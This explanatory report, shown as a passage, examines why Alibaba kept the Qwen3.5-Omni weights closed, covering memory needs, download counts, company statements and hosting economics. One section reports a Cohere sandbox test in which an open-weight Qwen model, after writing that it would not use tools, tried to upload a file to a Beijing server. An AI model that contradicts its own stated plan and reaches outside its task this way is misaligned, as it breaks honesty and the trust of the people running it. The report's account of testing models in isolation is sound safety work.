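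The fine-tuning service does not cover every model. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.5-plus* page lists fine-tuning as "Unsupported" for the April 2026 version of Qwen3.5-Plus. That version is the closest relative of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, so Alibaba may well not have offered fine-tuning for the Omni model either. Customers could still change the style of the answers by writing instructions and supplying a voice sample, but neither would teach the model to recognise an unfamiliar accent.

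The API comes closest to replacing the weights when a developer needs a version that won't change. Downloaded weights stay the same for as long as the developer keeps them. That matters to a researcher who wants others to repeat an experiment, or to a company that has tested its product with one version and doesn't want the answers to change. Alibaba lets customers request a dated version, such as "qwen3.5-omni-plus-2026-03-15", instead of whichever version is current.

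But Alibaba Cloud promises little about how long these versions last. It says it typically maintains one until a month after it releases the next, and it recommends the undated names because they have looser limits on the number of requests. It sometimes keeps a version longer. In April 2026 it still listed an Omni model from January 2025, although the next version had come out in March 2025. Customers can't rely on this, though, and they can't keep a version that Alibaba retires.

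### Studying the model from inside

API customers can see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Someone with the weights can also record the numbers that each component passes to the next. If the model misinterprets a speaker with a strong accent, for example, a researcher could use those numbers to check whether the error began in the audio encoder or in the Thinker.

Access to the components also lets developers put their own software between them. The Qwen team presented this as an advantage of Qwen3-Omni, in which a safety filter can check or change the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it. A developer using a hosted model can ask for a text answer, filter it and have a different program read it aloud, but loses the Talker's voice.

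Outsiders can also test a downloadable model in conditions they control. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, did this with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026 and whose weights Qwen published under the Qwen Community License. In October, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* described a security test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. In one run, the model instead tried to upload a short test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, just after writing that it would not use tools. The sandbox blocked the attempt.

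According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the attempted upload happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model did the task normally when Cohere repeated the same prompt. Cohere could not tell whether the cause was a leftover from training or something deliberate. Outside researchers thought a leftover more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells competing models that customers can run privately. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

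Cohere could have caught a similar attempt by a hosted model, because its commands can run on the customer's computer. But Cohere would have had to leave a connection open to Alibaba's servers, and Alibaba could have seen the tests and changed the model between them. With the weights, Cohere could cut the connection and run the same model as often as it liked.

The result also weakens the argument for running models privately, which is why Cohere publicised it. A company that downloads a model and lets it run commands on a computer with internet access must also restrict the model's connections to guarantee that its data stays on that computer.

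### Memory, and who could have run the model

How many people could have used the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni depends mostly on how much memory the weights would need, which is the number of parameters times the number of bytes per parameter. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantization compresses the weights by storing each number less precisely, often at 4 bits, or half a byte.

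| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni (Thinker only) | 30B | 60GB | 15GB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125B | 250GB | About 63GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 794GB | About 199GB |

The last row is close to the 807GB that Willison gave for the download. The table's figures are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the conversation and any attached recordings. A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different parameters, so all of them must be available.

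Anyone with the weights can compress a model, and outsiders often do so within days or weeks of a release. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) described running that model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia, using compressed files of 72.5GB and 78.9GB made by Unsloth. The files are less than a third the size of the 16-bit weights. Another developer made *Qwen3.8 Flash Next AWQ*, a version for larger machines that stores only part of the model at 4 bits, and tested it on four 80GB graphics cards. API customers cannot compress Qwen3.5-Omni, but they can switch from Plus to Flash if Plus is too slow.

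Plus probably has around 400 billion parameters, so its weights would take about 800GB at 16 bits or 200GB at 4 bits. A good gaming card has 24GB or 32GB of memory. Dell's Hugging Face page for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lists a Dell XE9680 server with Nvidia H200 chips as compatible hardware. Each of those chips has 141GB of memory, so the 16-bit weights alone would fill almost six of them. A few enthusiasts own machines that could hold the 4-bit version.

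Hosting firms already have such servers and can share each one among many customers. In the team's tests, Plus's Thinker generated 57 tokens a second when handling one spoken request at a time, and 266 in total when handling eight at once. Each customer waited longer for the first sound, 955 milliseconds instead of 435, but the same hardware did more than four times as much work. A hobbyist who bought that server would leave it idle for most of the day. Well-equipped laboratories could also have used the weights to study Plus's internals or train it further. Most individual developers would still have had to use Plus through someone else's server, but they could have chosen the provider.

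A published Flash or Light might have been easier for developers to run themselves. Alibaba Cloud does not disclose parameter counts for its commercial models, but Unsloth's page confirms that the hosted Qwen3.5-Flash corresponds to a published model with 35 billion parameters. If Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash is about the same size, its weights would take about 70GB at 16 bits and 18GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version might just fit on a gaming card with 24GB of memory, depending on the size of the speech components and the length of the recordings.

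Flash also scored higher than the published Qwen3-Omni on two audio tests, with 80.4 against 77.5 on MMAU and 87.8 against 85.5 on VoiceBench. If the team ran the tests the same way for both generations, developers with Flash's weights could have had a better Omni model than the one they were using, possibly without buying new hardware. Light would presumably have needed even less memory.

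## What reasons did Alibaba give?

Alibaba Cloud gave one explanation for withholding the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni. It told the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper, that developers were less interested in the Omni models than in other Qwen models, and cited download figures from Hugging Face. A Qwen researcher also wrote on X about the team's priorities around that time, but was probably referring to a different model.

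Judging by The Decoder's account of the announcement, Alibaba did not explain at launch why it withheld the weights. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, published in April, does not give a reason either.

### The statement to the newspaper

The fullest account of what Alibaba Cloud said comes from Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean technology site DigitalToday, who summarised the SCMP's article. According to Hwang, Alibaba Cloud cited Hugging Face downloads as a reason and described the Omni series as "relatively less popular among developers". The exact wording deserves less weight than usual because it comes through a summary and probably a translation.

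The original article, headlined "Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance", appeared on the evening of Thursday 2 April 2026, three days after the launch, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud* topic page. Hwang says Wednesday, which is probably a slip.

Alibaba owns the SCMP, as Jiang disclosed the previous September in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Omni tops Hugging Face AI ranking as Chinese open systems flourish*. The newspaper is therefore unlikely to have badly misrepresented the company's position, but it may have been slower than a rival to challenge it. Still, the headline writer did not adopt the company's explanation of unpopularity with developers. That is a reason to neglect a model, while the headline describes companies closing their models to earn more and perform better.

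The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* and OODA Loop's *Alibaba’s New Multimodal AI Model is Not Open-Source* also link the decision to revenue from enterprise customers. That explanation may well be right, but it is not the reason Alibaba Cloud gave for Omni.

### How a model can top the list and still have few downloads

The two earlier Omni models appeared popular when they came out. TechNode (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Omni topped Hugging Face's model rankings on 2 April 2025, ahead of DeepSeek-V3-0324, a text model from one of Alibaba's main Chinese rivals. Qwen3-Omni was also first on 28 September 2025, according to Zhitong's *Alibaba Tongyi's 7 major models dominate the top ten global open-source rankings* (2025), and Jiang found it still first the next day, six days after Alibaba unveiled it.

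Jiang was describing the trending list, and the other two reports probably were too. That list ranks models by recent activity, such as new "likes" from users, so new models have an advantage and the order changes quickly. Zhitong counted seven Alibaba models in the top ten on 28 September, and Jiang counted five the next day.

Hugging Face's download count measures requests for a model's files, and many of those requests are automated. For example, a company's program may fetch the same small text model every time it starts a new server or runs a test. The count then rises every day, even though nobody involved is excited about the model or clicks "like".

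A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 20,000 people download an Omni model out of curiosity in its first week, and downloads then settle at 500 a week. Suppose also that 2,000 automated systems each download an older text model once a day, for a total of 14,000 downloads a week. The Omni model leads in both downloads and likes in its first week. But after 26 weeks it has 32,500 downloads, while the text model, which may never have trended, has had 364,000 over the same period, about eleven times as many.

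Alibaba Cloud's claim is therefore compatible with both first places, and it is probably true. More programs need to process text than need to understand and produce speech. Qwen's text models also come in sizes small enough to run on almost any device. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters, while Qwen3-Omni requires a 30-billion-parameter Thinker plus its other components. Hwang attributes Qwen's growth on Hugging Face largely to its many small models.

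But a model could be "relatively less popular" than the rest of Qwen, even far behind its text models, and still be one of the more widely used speech models that anyone can download. By April 2025, according to TechNode, other developers had made more than 100,000 derivative models from the Qwen series, which put it ahead of Meta's Llama as the largest open model family in the world.

Hwang's summary doesn't include download numbers for Omni, the models Alibaba Cloud compared it with, or the period covered. The choice of models and period could change the result a great deal. For example, comparing total downloads for each series would count the eight original Qwen3 text models but only three Qwen3-Omni models. It would be fairer to compare Qwen3-Omni with a text or image model of about the same size, over the same number of months after release. Without such a comparison, the claim is evidence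 that Omni had fewer downloads, but not that there was little demand for it.

### What the counts leave out

Hugging Face's figures also miss a lot of use. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that they cover only activity on the site itself. They leave out API requests, private deployments and models downloaded elsewhere, including from Alibaba's own site, ModelScope.

Download counts barely reflect private deployments. A hospital that downloads Qwen3-Omni once and copies it to fifty machines adds one download, or a handful, while a hobbyist whose script downloads a tiny text model every morning adds 365 a year. The counts for Qwen's text models also miss private deployments, so including them would not necessarily reverse the ranking, but downloads are a poor measure of how much people would miss the weights.

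ModelScope is probably the more serious omission. Developers in mainland China have had trouble reaching Hugging Face for years, and transcribing Chinese dialects is one of Qwen3.5-Omni's greatest strengths. Developers who use ModelScope therefore probably account for much of the demand for the model. Alibaba runs both ModelScope and the Omni API, so it could see the figures for both, yet Hwang mentions only Hugging Face.

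Downloads also depend on what the developer publishes. Businesses could not use the small 3B Omni model, there was no small Qwen3-Omni, and the published Qwen3-Omni did not get the December 2025 update, all of which would have reduced downloads. It is a little unfair to cite a model's low downloads after not updating it for six months, although Alibaba may have neglected it because the early numbers were poor.

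### What low demand can explain

The best evidence for Alibaba Cloud's explanation is how differently Alibaba treated Qwen3.6-Plus, a hosted-only model it launched the same week. Qwen3.6-Plus belongs to the main Qwen line, where demand for weights is greatest. Alibaba promised smaller open models for that series and later published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba Cloud describes as competitive with open models from Google's Gemma family. Releasing a downloadable model for the main line but not for the less popular Omni line is what one would expect if Alibaba was allocating its effort by demand.

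The timing fits low popularity less well as an explanation, because Alibaba already had six months of download figures for Qwen2.5-Omni when it published Qwen3-Omni in September 2025. If those figures were low, Alibaba published the successor anyway. Perhaps it wanted to see how a second generation did before drawing any conclusion. But low popularity had not much deterred the company from releasing other models either. TNW reports that Alibaba has open-sourced more than 460 models, and most of those can't have been popular.

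Low demand is a better reason not to build a model than to withhold one that already exists. By 30 March, Alibaba had built Qwen3.5-Omni and was serving it to customers. If Plus takes up about 800GB, uploading it over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second business connection would take less than two hours. Flash would take roughly ten minutes if it has about 35 billion parameters. Hugging Face hosts public models for free, and Qwen already had an account there with a demo of Qwen3.5-Omni.

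Releasing the weights would have taken more work than uploading them. Other people need code that can run the model, and existing programs would not have supported Qwen3.5-Omni's new way of interleaving text and speech. The team measured its response times on an internal version of vLLM, not the public one. Someone would have had to clean up that code or rewrite it for the public version, write instructions, and answer questions from people who couldn't get it to work. That might have taken a few engineers several weeks, and with few users expected, a manager could reasonably have given them something else to do.

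This explains a delay reasonably well, but it explains never publishing less well, because Alibaba could have uploaded the files with minimal instructions. Outside developers often write the missing software themselves if they want a model enough, and if they don't want it, nothing is lost. The team also found time in April to write a long technical report, which was surely more work than an upload.

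Low demand reduces the potential losses from publishing the weights as well as the benefits. If hardly anyone would download them, hardly anyone would stop paying for the API because of them. Low demand is therefore a reason to keep the model closed only if publishing has some other drawback that stays the same when downloads are few. One possible drawback is the staff time required. Another is competition from hosting firms, which download a model once and then sell access to it to thousands of customers. A single download by such a firm could cost Alibaba more than 100,000 downloads by hobbyists, but Alibaba Cloud did not give this commercial reason.

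Even if few people wanted the weights, Alibaba probably saw customers or uses for Omni that had little to do with Hugging Face, such as voice features in its own products. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) reports another Omni model in September, with a context window about four times as large. Alibaba would be unlikely to keep spending on models it thought nobody wanted.

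### Chujie Zheng's post

Chujie Zheng, a researcher on the Qwen team, gave the other explanation. Hwang reports that Zheng wrote on X that building a flagship model with state-of-the-art performance was always the top priority, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly important or urgent.

Zheng made this remark on social media as an employee, so it carries less authority than a company statement about what Alibaba had decided, though it may be more candid about how the team thought. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* lists Zheng as a contributor, though not a core one, so the researcher had some connection with the Omni line.

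Hwang gives neither the date of the post nor the model that prompted it. Zheng must have written it by 2 April 2026, when the SCMP article appeared, and most likely not long before, since a reporter covering that week's launches would probably quote something recent. The wording suggests that Zheng was answering a question about the main Qwen series. Developers were used to getting a range of small models alongside each flagship in that series, but with Qwen3.6-Plus they had only the hosted flagship so far. The Omni line had never come in such a range. Zheng may still have been answering someone who had asked about Qwen3.5-Omni, but Hwang places the remark straight after Alibaba Cloud's explanation, which makes the connection look firmer than it is.

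If the remark does apply to Omni, it would explain why Alibaba withheld the weights of Flash and Light, but not those of Plus, which was the flagship and, by the team's account, state of the art in audio. A policy of building the flagship first doesn't determine whether the team publishes it.

The remark is partly right about Flash. Flash did much worse than Plus on difficult text problems, scoring 59.0 to Plus's 84.4 on one set of competition mathematics. It also transcribed 60 languages less accurately than Gemini, with an error rate of 10.75% against 7.32%. If the Qwen team wanted every published model to strengthen its reputation for frontier models, Flash would not have helped much.

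Flash was very competitive in Chinese speech, though. On KeSpeech, a test that covers Mandarin and regional dialects, its error rate was 4.47%, while Gemini's was 23.67%. It also beat Plus at transcribing Chinese singing, with an error rate of 1.11% against 1.49%. Developers choosing a model to download would have compared Flash with Qwen3-Omni rather than Gemini, which they could not download. Flash beat Qwen3-Omni on the two audio tests that allow a comparison.

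Taken at face value, Zheng's "not urgent" leaves room for a smaller Omni model to appear once the team had finished its flagship. But this explanation has the same weakness as the argument from downloads, because Flash was already finished and on sale when Alibaba announced the series.

### The promise of "developer-friendly sizes"

When Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April, it promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". GMT Eight's *Alibaba’s Qwen3.6-Plus* (2026) describes the launch as a turn towards closed, higher-margin AI, and also reports the company's assurance that it would keep contributing to open source. The promise is slightly at odds with Zheng's post, but the two are compatible if the small models were coming and the team was in no hurry to release them.

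The phrase implies that Alibaba releases the weights of its small models and keeps the large ones hosted. That would explain why it withheld Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, but not why it withheld Light, or Flash if Flash is about as large as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. By this standard, which Alibaba set three days after the Omni launch, it should have released the weights of at least one Omni model.

Alibaba probably did not mean the promise to cover Omni. According to BestHub's *How Alibaba’s New Qwen3.5‑Omni, Wan2.7‑Image, and Qwen3.6‑Plus Redefine Multimodal AI*, the company planned smaller open versions of all three of that week's closed models, including Omni and the image generator Wan2.7-Image. But BestHub republishes condensed versions of other people's articles, and most likely someone along the way extended a promise about Qwen3.6 to the other two. A developer who read the article that April would have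 had some reason to wait for a small Qwen3.5-Omni, but no commitment from Alibaba to publish one.

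## Why might selling access pay better than publishing weights?

Most observers thought Alibaba had withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni to earn more from business customers, regardless of what the company said about download counts. That is plausible, but the reports that spread this explanation rarely cited a source. Alibaba had also spent years arguing that free models were good for its business.

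### Where the revenue explanation came from

When Alibaba launched the model, The Information, a technology news site, wrote that the company was "focusing on generating more revenue from enterprise customers" instead of offering free downloads. The opening of the report, which OODA Loop reproduced, doesn't attribute this claim to anyone, and it calls the decision a sign of a "potential change" in strategy. The Information's summary of an article about another closed model is more definite, saying that Alibaba "is shifting its focus" to selling proprietary models to companies.

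Bloomberg published *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* (Ding, 2026) on 2 April 2026, the day Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus. Ding wrote that Alibaba was keen to make money from AI, partly to offset weakness in its e-commerce business. Ding gives no source for this motive but supports it by noting that the company was restructuring its AI businesses, had launched an AI service for companies called Wukong in March, and had raised its cloud and storage prices by as much as 34%. This is good evidence that Alibaba wanted more revenue from AI, but weaker evidence that it withheld the Omni weights for that reason.

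ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, says in *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* that "teams training Chinese AI models need to make money." Its examples include Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. The article bases its argument on how little funding Chinese AI companies can raise, and it cites no one at Alibaba.

Other outlets repeated the explanation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026) says that Alibaba released several closed models because it "seeks to generate more profit from its AI business", again without a source. Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* credits Bloomberg and two Chinese outlets. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a later article about another closed Qwen model, says only that Alibaba's recent decisions "suggest" it wanted revenue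 more than reach. One of those decisions was to start charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool.

### How free models were supposed to make money

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, explained the older strategy to students at the University of Hong Kong in November 2025. When the interviewer asked how Alibaba made money by being so generous, Tsai replied, "We don't make money from AI, that's the answer," according to the South China Morning Post. He was referring to the models themselves.

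Tsai compared Alibaba's business to a hotel. Most people who need a room for the night rent one rather than build a hotel, and they may also pay for room service or a spa treatment. Similarly, many companies would rather rent computers from Alibaba than buy and maintain the ones Qwen needs, and they may then also pay for storage, databases and security.

The programmer Joel Spolsky described this strategy in 2002 as commoditising your complement. A complement is something people use with the product a company sells, and making it cheap or free increases demand for that product. For example, Google gave phone makers the Android operating system, which brought more people to its search engine. Qwen was the complement to the cloud computing that Alibaba sold.

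Alibaba was well placed to benefit because it already had the largest cloud business in China. The South China Morning Post, citing the research firm Omdia, put its market share at about 36%. The newspaper also reported that cloud revenue had been Alibaba's biggest source of growth since 2024, the year after the company first published Qwen weights. The free models may not have caused that growth, since demand for AI computing was rising quickly almost everywhere.

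### What happens when other companies can host the model

The weakness of this strategy is that customers who don't want to run Qwen themselves can use another hosting firm instead of Alibaba. Every host offers the same model, so customers have little reason to pay one much more than another, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

The rival host has also paid nothing to train the model, so it can stay in business on a small margin over its computing costs. Alibaba has to pay for researchers, data and the next round of training as well. If Alibaba keeps the weights, it is the model's only seller and can charge more, though some customers will leave for other companies' models.

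An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose customers would use 100 billion tokens a month of a published model, and a million tokens cost any host $1.00 to serve. Competition holds the price at $1.10. Alibaba serves 40 billion tokens, and rival hosts serve the rest. Alibaba makes a profit of 10 cents per million tokens, or $4,000 a month.

Now suppose Alibaba withholds the weights and charges $1.50, so that it earns 50 cents per million tokens. It needs to sell only 8,000 million tokens, or 8 billion, to make the same $4,000. Alibaba could lose 92% of the original use of the model before exclusivity stopped paying. In general, if *c* is the cost of serving a million tokens, the break-even volume is

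exclusive volume = open volume × (competitive price − *c*) / (exclusive price − *c*)

where "open volume" is what Alibaba itself would serve if it published the weights. Training costs don't appear in the formula because Alibaba has already paid them in both cases.

This calculation strongly favors exclusivity, but it leaves out what Alibaba earns from complementary services. Suppose that Alibaba also makes 40 cents from storage and other services for every million tokens it serves. Suppose too that the free weights attract customers who run the model themselves and never buy tokens from Alibaba, but whose spending on its other cloud services adds $20,000 a month to its profit. Finally, other companies' models might limit what Alibaba can charge for an exclusive one. The table adds these assumptions one at a time.

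| Assumptions | Monthly profit with published weights | Profit per million tokens with exclusive access | Exclusivity stops paying below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | $4,000 | $0.50 | 8 billion tokens |
| Other services earn $0.40 per million tokens | $20,000 | $0.90 | 22 billion tokens |
| Free weights also bring in $20,000 a month | $40,000 | $0.90 | 44 billion tokens |
| Competing models also limit the exclusive price to $1.20 | $40,000 | $0.60 | 67 billion tokens |

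Under the last set of assumptions, Alibaba would have to sell far more tokens as the only host than the 40 billion it sold as one of several. It might not have enough computers for that. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in May 2026 that "there isn't a single card on our servers that is idle", according to Barchart's *Alibaba Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. If Alibaba could serve no more than 40 billion tokens in this example, exclusivity would earn more than publishing under the first two sets of assumptions and less under the other two.

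Whether selling access pays better depends mostly on how much business free weights would bring in and how much more Alibaba can charge by withholding them. Alibaba presumably has estimates of both, but outsiders have to guess from its prices and published results.

### What Alibaba could charge

The launch price of Qwen3.5-Omni is uncertain, but Alibaba's prices for related models give a rough idea of the market. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* reports that Alibaba Cloud charged $0.52 per million tokens of text input, $4.57 per million tokens of audio input and $18.13 per million tokens of audio output for the hosted version of Qwen3-Omni, the open predecessor.

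The older model used 12.5 tokens for each second of recorded speech, or 45,000 for an hour, which Alibaba charged about 21 cents to process. Qwen3.5-Omni needs half as many tokens, so an hour would cost about 10 cents at the same price per token. Alibaba could have doubled that price without charging more for an hour of speech than before.

Those prices also suggest that competition between hosts had not lowered the price of Qwen3-Omni much. Alibaba charged almost nine times as much for an audio token as for a text token. The same Thinker processes both, and although the audio encoder adds some work, it probably doesn't make an audio token nine times as expensive to process. Alibaba was therefore probably making a good margin on audio, even though anyone could download the model and sell access for less.

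Few hosting firms may have tried to offer Omni models. An Omni model is harder to host than a text model because it needs software for streaming sound in and out, and demand for it is lower if Alibaba Cloud's account of its popularity is right. If so, Alibaba had few rivals and less to gain from shutting them out by withholding the weights. The economic case for exclusivity is stronger for a popular text model that dozens of firms can put online within days.

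Closed models are not necessarily expensive. Qwen3.6-Plus started at 2 yuan ($0.29) per million input tokens, according to CnTechPost. The Executive Brief's *Alibaba’s $0.40 Qwen moves closed, multimodal AI closer to every workflow* lists Qwen3.7-Plus, a later closed model that also accepts images and video, at $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. Withholding the weights stops other firms from selling the same model, but they can still sell a similar one.

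One such rival is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Decoder linked Alibaba's closed models to intense competition between ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud division, and Caixin Global's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) mentions ByteDance and DeepSeek as the competitors behind Alibaba's restructuring. Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (2026) reports that ByteDance had kept most of its models proprietary and still built China's most-used AI app, Doubao. The app had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026. A manager at Alibaba could reasonably have concluded that a Chinese company didn't need to give its models away to find users.

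ByteDance could also learn from or host anything Alibaba published, while Alibaba got little in return. But ByteDance's own models limited what Alibaba could charge for access to a closed model. DeepSeek, which gives its models away, probably limited the price even more. When it cut the API prices of its V4 model later in the spring, it started a price war that pushed down the shares of two other Chinese AI companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, according to The Standard's *What the Chinese AI market showcases to the world*.

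ChinaTalk notes that Chinese AI companies are partly sheltered from Western rivals at home, since OpenAI does not allow direct access from China and Anthropic has cut off Chinese use. Alibaba can therefore sustain a higher price more easily in Beijing than in Singapore, where a customer could choose Gemini instead of Qwen3.5-Omni.

### What Alibaba's accounts show

Alibaba's cloud business was growing quickly but was not very profitable. In results published on 19 March 2026, Alibaba (2026) reported cloud revenue of 43.3 billion yuan ($6.2 billion) for the last quarter of 2025, up 36% from a year earlier. The cloud business's adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit that leaves out some costs such as share-based pay, was 3.9 billion yuan. That is a margin of 9%, slightly lower than the year before.

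| Quarter | Cloud revenue (billion yuan) | Adjusted EBITA (billion yuan) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 31.7 | 3.1 | 9.9% |
| October to December 2025 | 43.3 | 3.9 | 9.0% |
| April to June 2026 | 48.4 | 5.6 | 11.6% |
| July to September 2026 | 61.0 | About 8.8 | 14.5% |

The last two rows include T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design business, which the company merged with its cloud business in its accounts from June. The revenue in the final row comes from EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026), and the margin comes from 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026), a Beijing News report.

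The South China Morning Post contrasts Alibaba's single-digit margin with margins of 40 to 50% at OpenAI and Anthropic, which it attributes to their exclusive control over inference. The comparison is misleading because the margins measure different things. Alibaba's is what remains after staff, sales and most other running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money in 2025, so their figures are almost certainly gross margins, which deduct only the direct cost of providing the service. Exclusive models probably earn more per token, but the gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

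The cost of developing Qwen also falls mostly outside the cloud figures. At the end of 2025, Alibaba counted it under "All others", a collection of businesses that lost 9.8 billion yuan in the quarter. From the June 2026 quarter, the company reported its AI labs and applications separately. Alibaba (2026) put their loss for that quarter at 13.9 billion yuan, on revenue of 3.3 billion. This loss was more than twice what the cloud business earned. It includes spending on the consumer Qwen app, so it overstates the cost of the models. Even so, Alibaba's chairman seems to have been right that the company was not making money from AI.

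These losses gave Alibaba a reason to charge for its models where it could. Bloomberg's point about e-commerce is a less convincing explanation for any one model. Operating profit in Alibaba's Chinese e-commerce group fell by 25.8 billion yuan between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, while profit in the cloud business rose by 0.8 billion. Revenue from a speech model was not going to offset that fall soon. The fall was also partly deliberate, since Alibaba attributed it mainly to investment in quick commerce (delivering food and other goods within about an hour), user experience and technology.

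Gordon links the 66% drop in Alibaba's net income to its 123 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2025. But that drop was for the December quarter alone, and Alibaba attributed it mainly to the same investments it had cited before. Spending on data centres mainly reduces profit later, as the equipment loses value.

### The target of $100 billion

On 19 March, eleven days before the launch of Qwen3.5-Omni, Wu told investors that Alibaba aimed to pass $100 billion in combined cloud and AI revenue from outside customers within five years, according to VectorShift's transcript of the call. The target includes ordinary cloud computing, though The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, called it a target for AI revenue.

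The $100 billion target seems to be for annual revenue. A total of $100 billion over five years would have been unambitious, since Alibaba Cloud had already taken more than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) from outside customers in the first eleven months of its financial year. Reaching $100 billion a year from there would require revenue to grow by about 45% annually. It was growing at 35% when Wu announced the target, though growth later reached 64%. Morningstar, an investment research firm, forecast cloud revenue of 656 billion yuan (about $94 billion) for the year to March 2031.

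Wu said that model-as-a-service, which charges customers by usage for access to hosted models, would become the cloud division's largest product. Alibaba would move from "selling resources to selling intelligence", in the transcript's translation. Token use on Model Studio had grown sixfold in three months, and companies were starting to treat tokens as a production cost instead of part of their IT budget.

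This is the closest thing to evidence from Alibaba itself that it withheld the weights for revenue. A company that expects hosted models to become its main cloud product has an obvious reason to stop giving competitors the same models for free. But Wu did not say the target required closed models. Wu also expected many medium-sized and large companies to keep running AI privately, for security or other reasons, and described them as a large opportunity for Alibaba's computing business. Those customers need models they can install on machines they control, and publishing weights is one way to provide such models.

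In March 2026, selling access to models was still a fairly small business for Alibaba. Alibaba (2026) reported that AI products made up 30% of the cloud division's revenue from outside customers in the first quarter of the year. It expected model and application services, including Model Studio, to reach an annual rate of 10 billion yuan in the next quarter. Alibaba's AI products brought in 12.4 billion yuan in that quarter, an annual rate of about 50 billion, so model and application services would have been about a fifth of AI revenue and about 5% of all cloud revenue. These shares are estimates because the two measures may not cover exactly the same products and a rate at one point in the quarter can differ from the average.

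Much of the remaining AI revenue presumably came from renting out computing power. Alibaba can earn that money whether a customer runs Qwen, DeepSeek or the customer's own model. The older strategy still supported most of the business when Alibaba withheld Qwen3.5-Omni, although management expected the balance to change quickly. In May it forecast that model and application services would reach an annual rate of 30 billion yuan by the end of the year.

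The later improvement in Alibaba's cloud margins is weak evidence that withholding weights paid off. Alibaba attributed the June quarter's improvement to "quality earnings and operating leverage", which roughly means more profitable business and fixed costs spread over more sales. Margins rose again in the September quarter, after Alibaba published the weights of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max in August.

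### ChinaTalk's argument about funding

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies cannot afford to give their best models away because investors won't cover the losses. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, put $20 million into Alibaba early on and has since put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI, but nothing into Chinese AI companies. By ChinaTalk's count, Gulf investors put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Beijing had praised open-source AI in policy documents but had not funded it. ChinaTalk concedes that small open models might help a Chinese company find customers abroad, but argues that they would not pay for a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power.

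Gordon's figures also support this. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone, while Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese start-up, was valued at $18 billion.

This argument fits a start-up much better than Alibaba. At the end of 2025, Alibaba had 560 billion yuan ($80 billion) in cash and other liquid investments, and in May 2026 it approved a dividend of about $2.5 billion, so it could afford to publish a speech model it had already trained. But it was spending quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent 17.3 billion yuan more than its operations brought in, according to Barchart, and in the second quarter the figure was 44.7 billion, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure. Executives who spend at that rate have to show shareholders where the returns will come from, and revenue from hosted models is easier to present as a return than a download count.

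### Zhipu's experience

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, is the kind of company ChinaTalk described. It became known for its open models and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, and Gordon puts its losses at 4.7 billion yuan, more than six times as much. In the spring of 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model.

Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and the number of requests still rose by 400%, according to the South China Morning Post's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say*. The most likely cause of the increase in requests is the spread of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which send many requests to complete one task. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the company wanted to earn a larger share of its revenue from the cloud and cited Anthropic as the example to follow.

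Zhipu's accounts show a shift towards hosted models, though customers kept buying private installations in 2025. Cloud services' share of revenue rose from 15.5% in 2024 to 26.3% in 2025. Total revenue more than doubled, so cloud revenue roughly quadrupled, from about 48 million yuan to 190 million. Revenue from the rest of the business, which is mostly installing models on customers' own machines, also doubled, from about 264 million yuan to 534 million.

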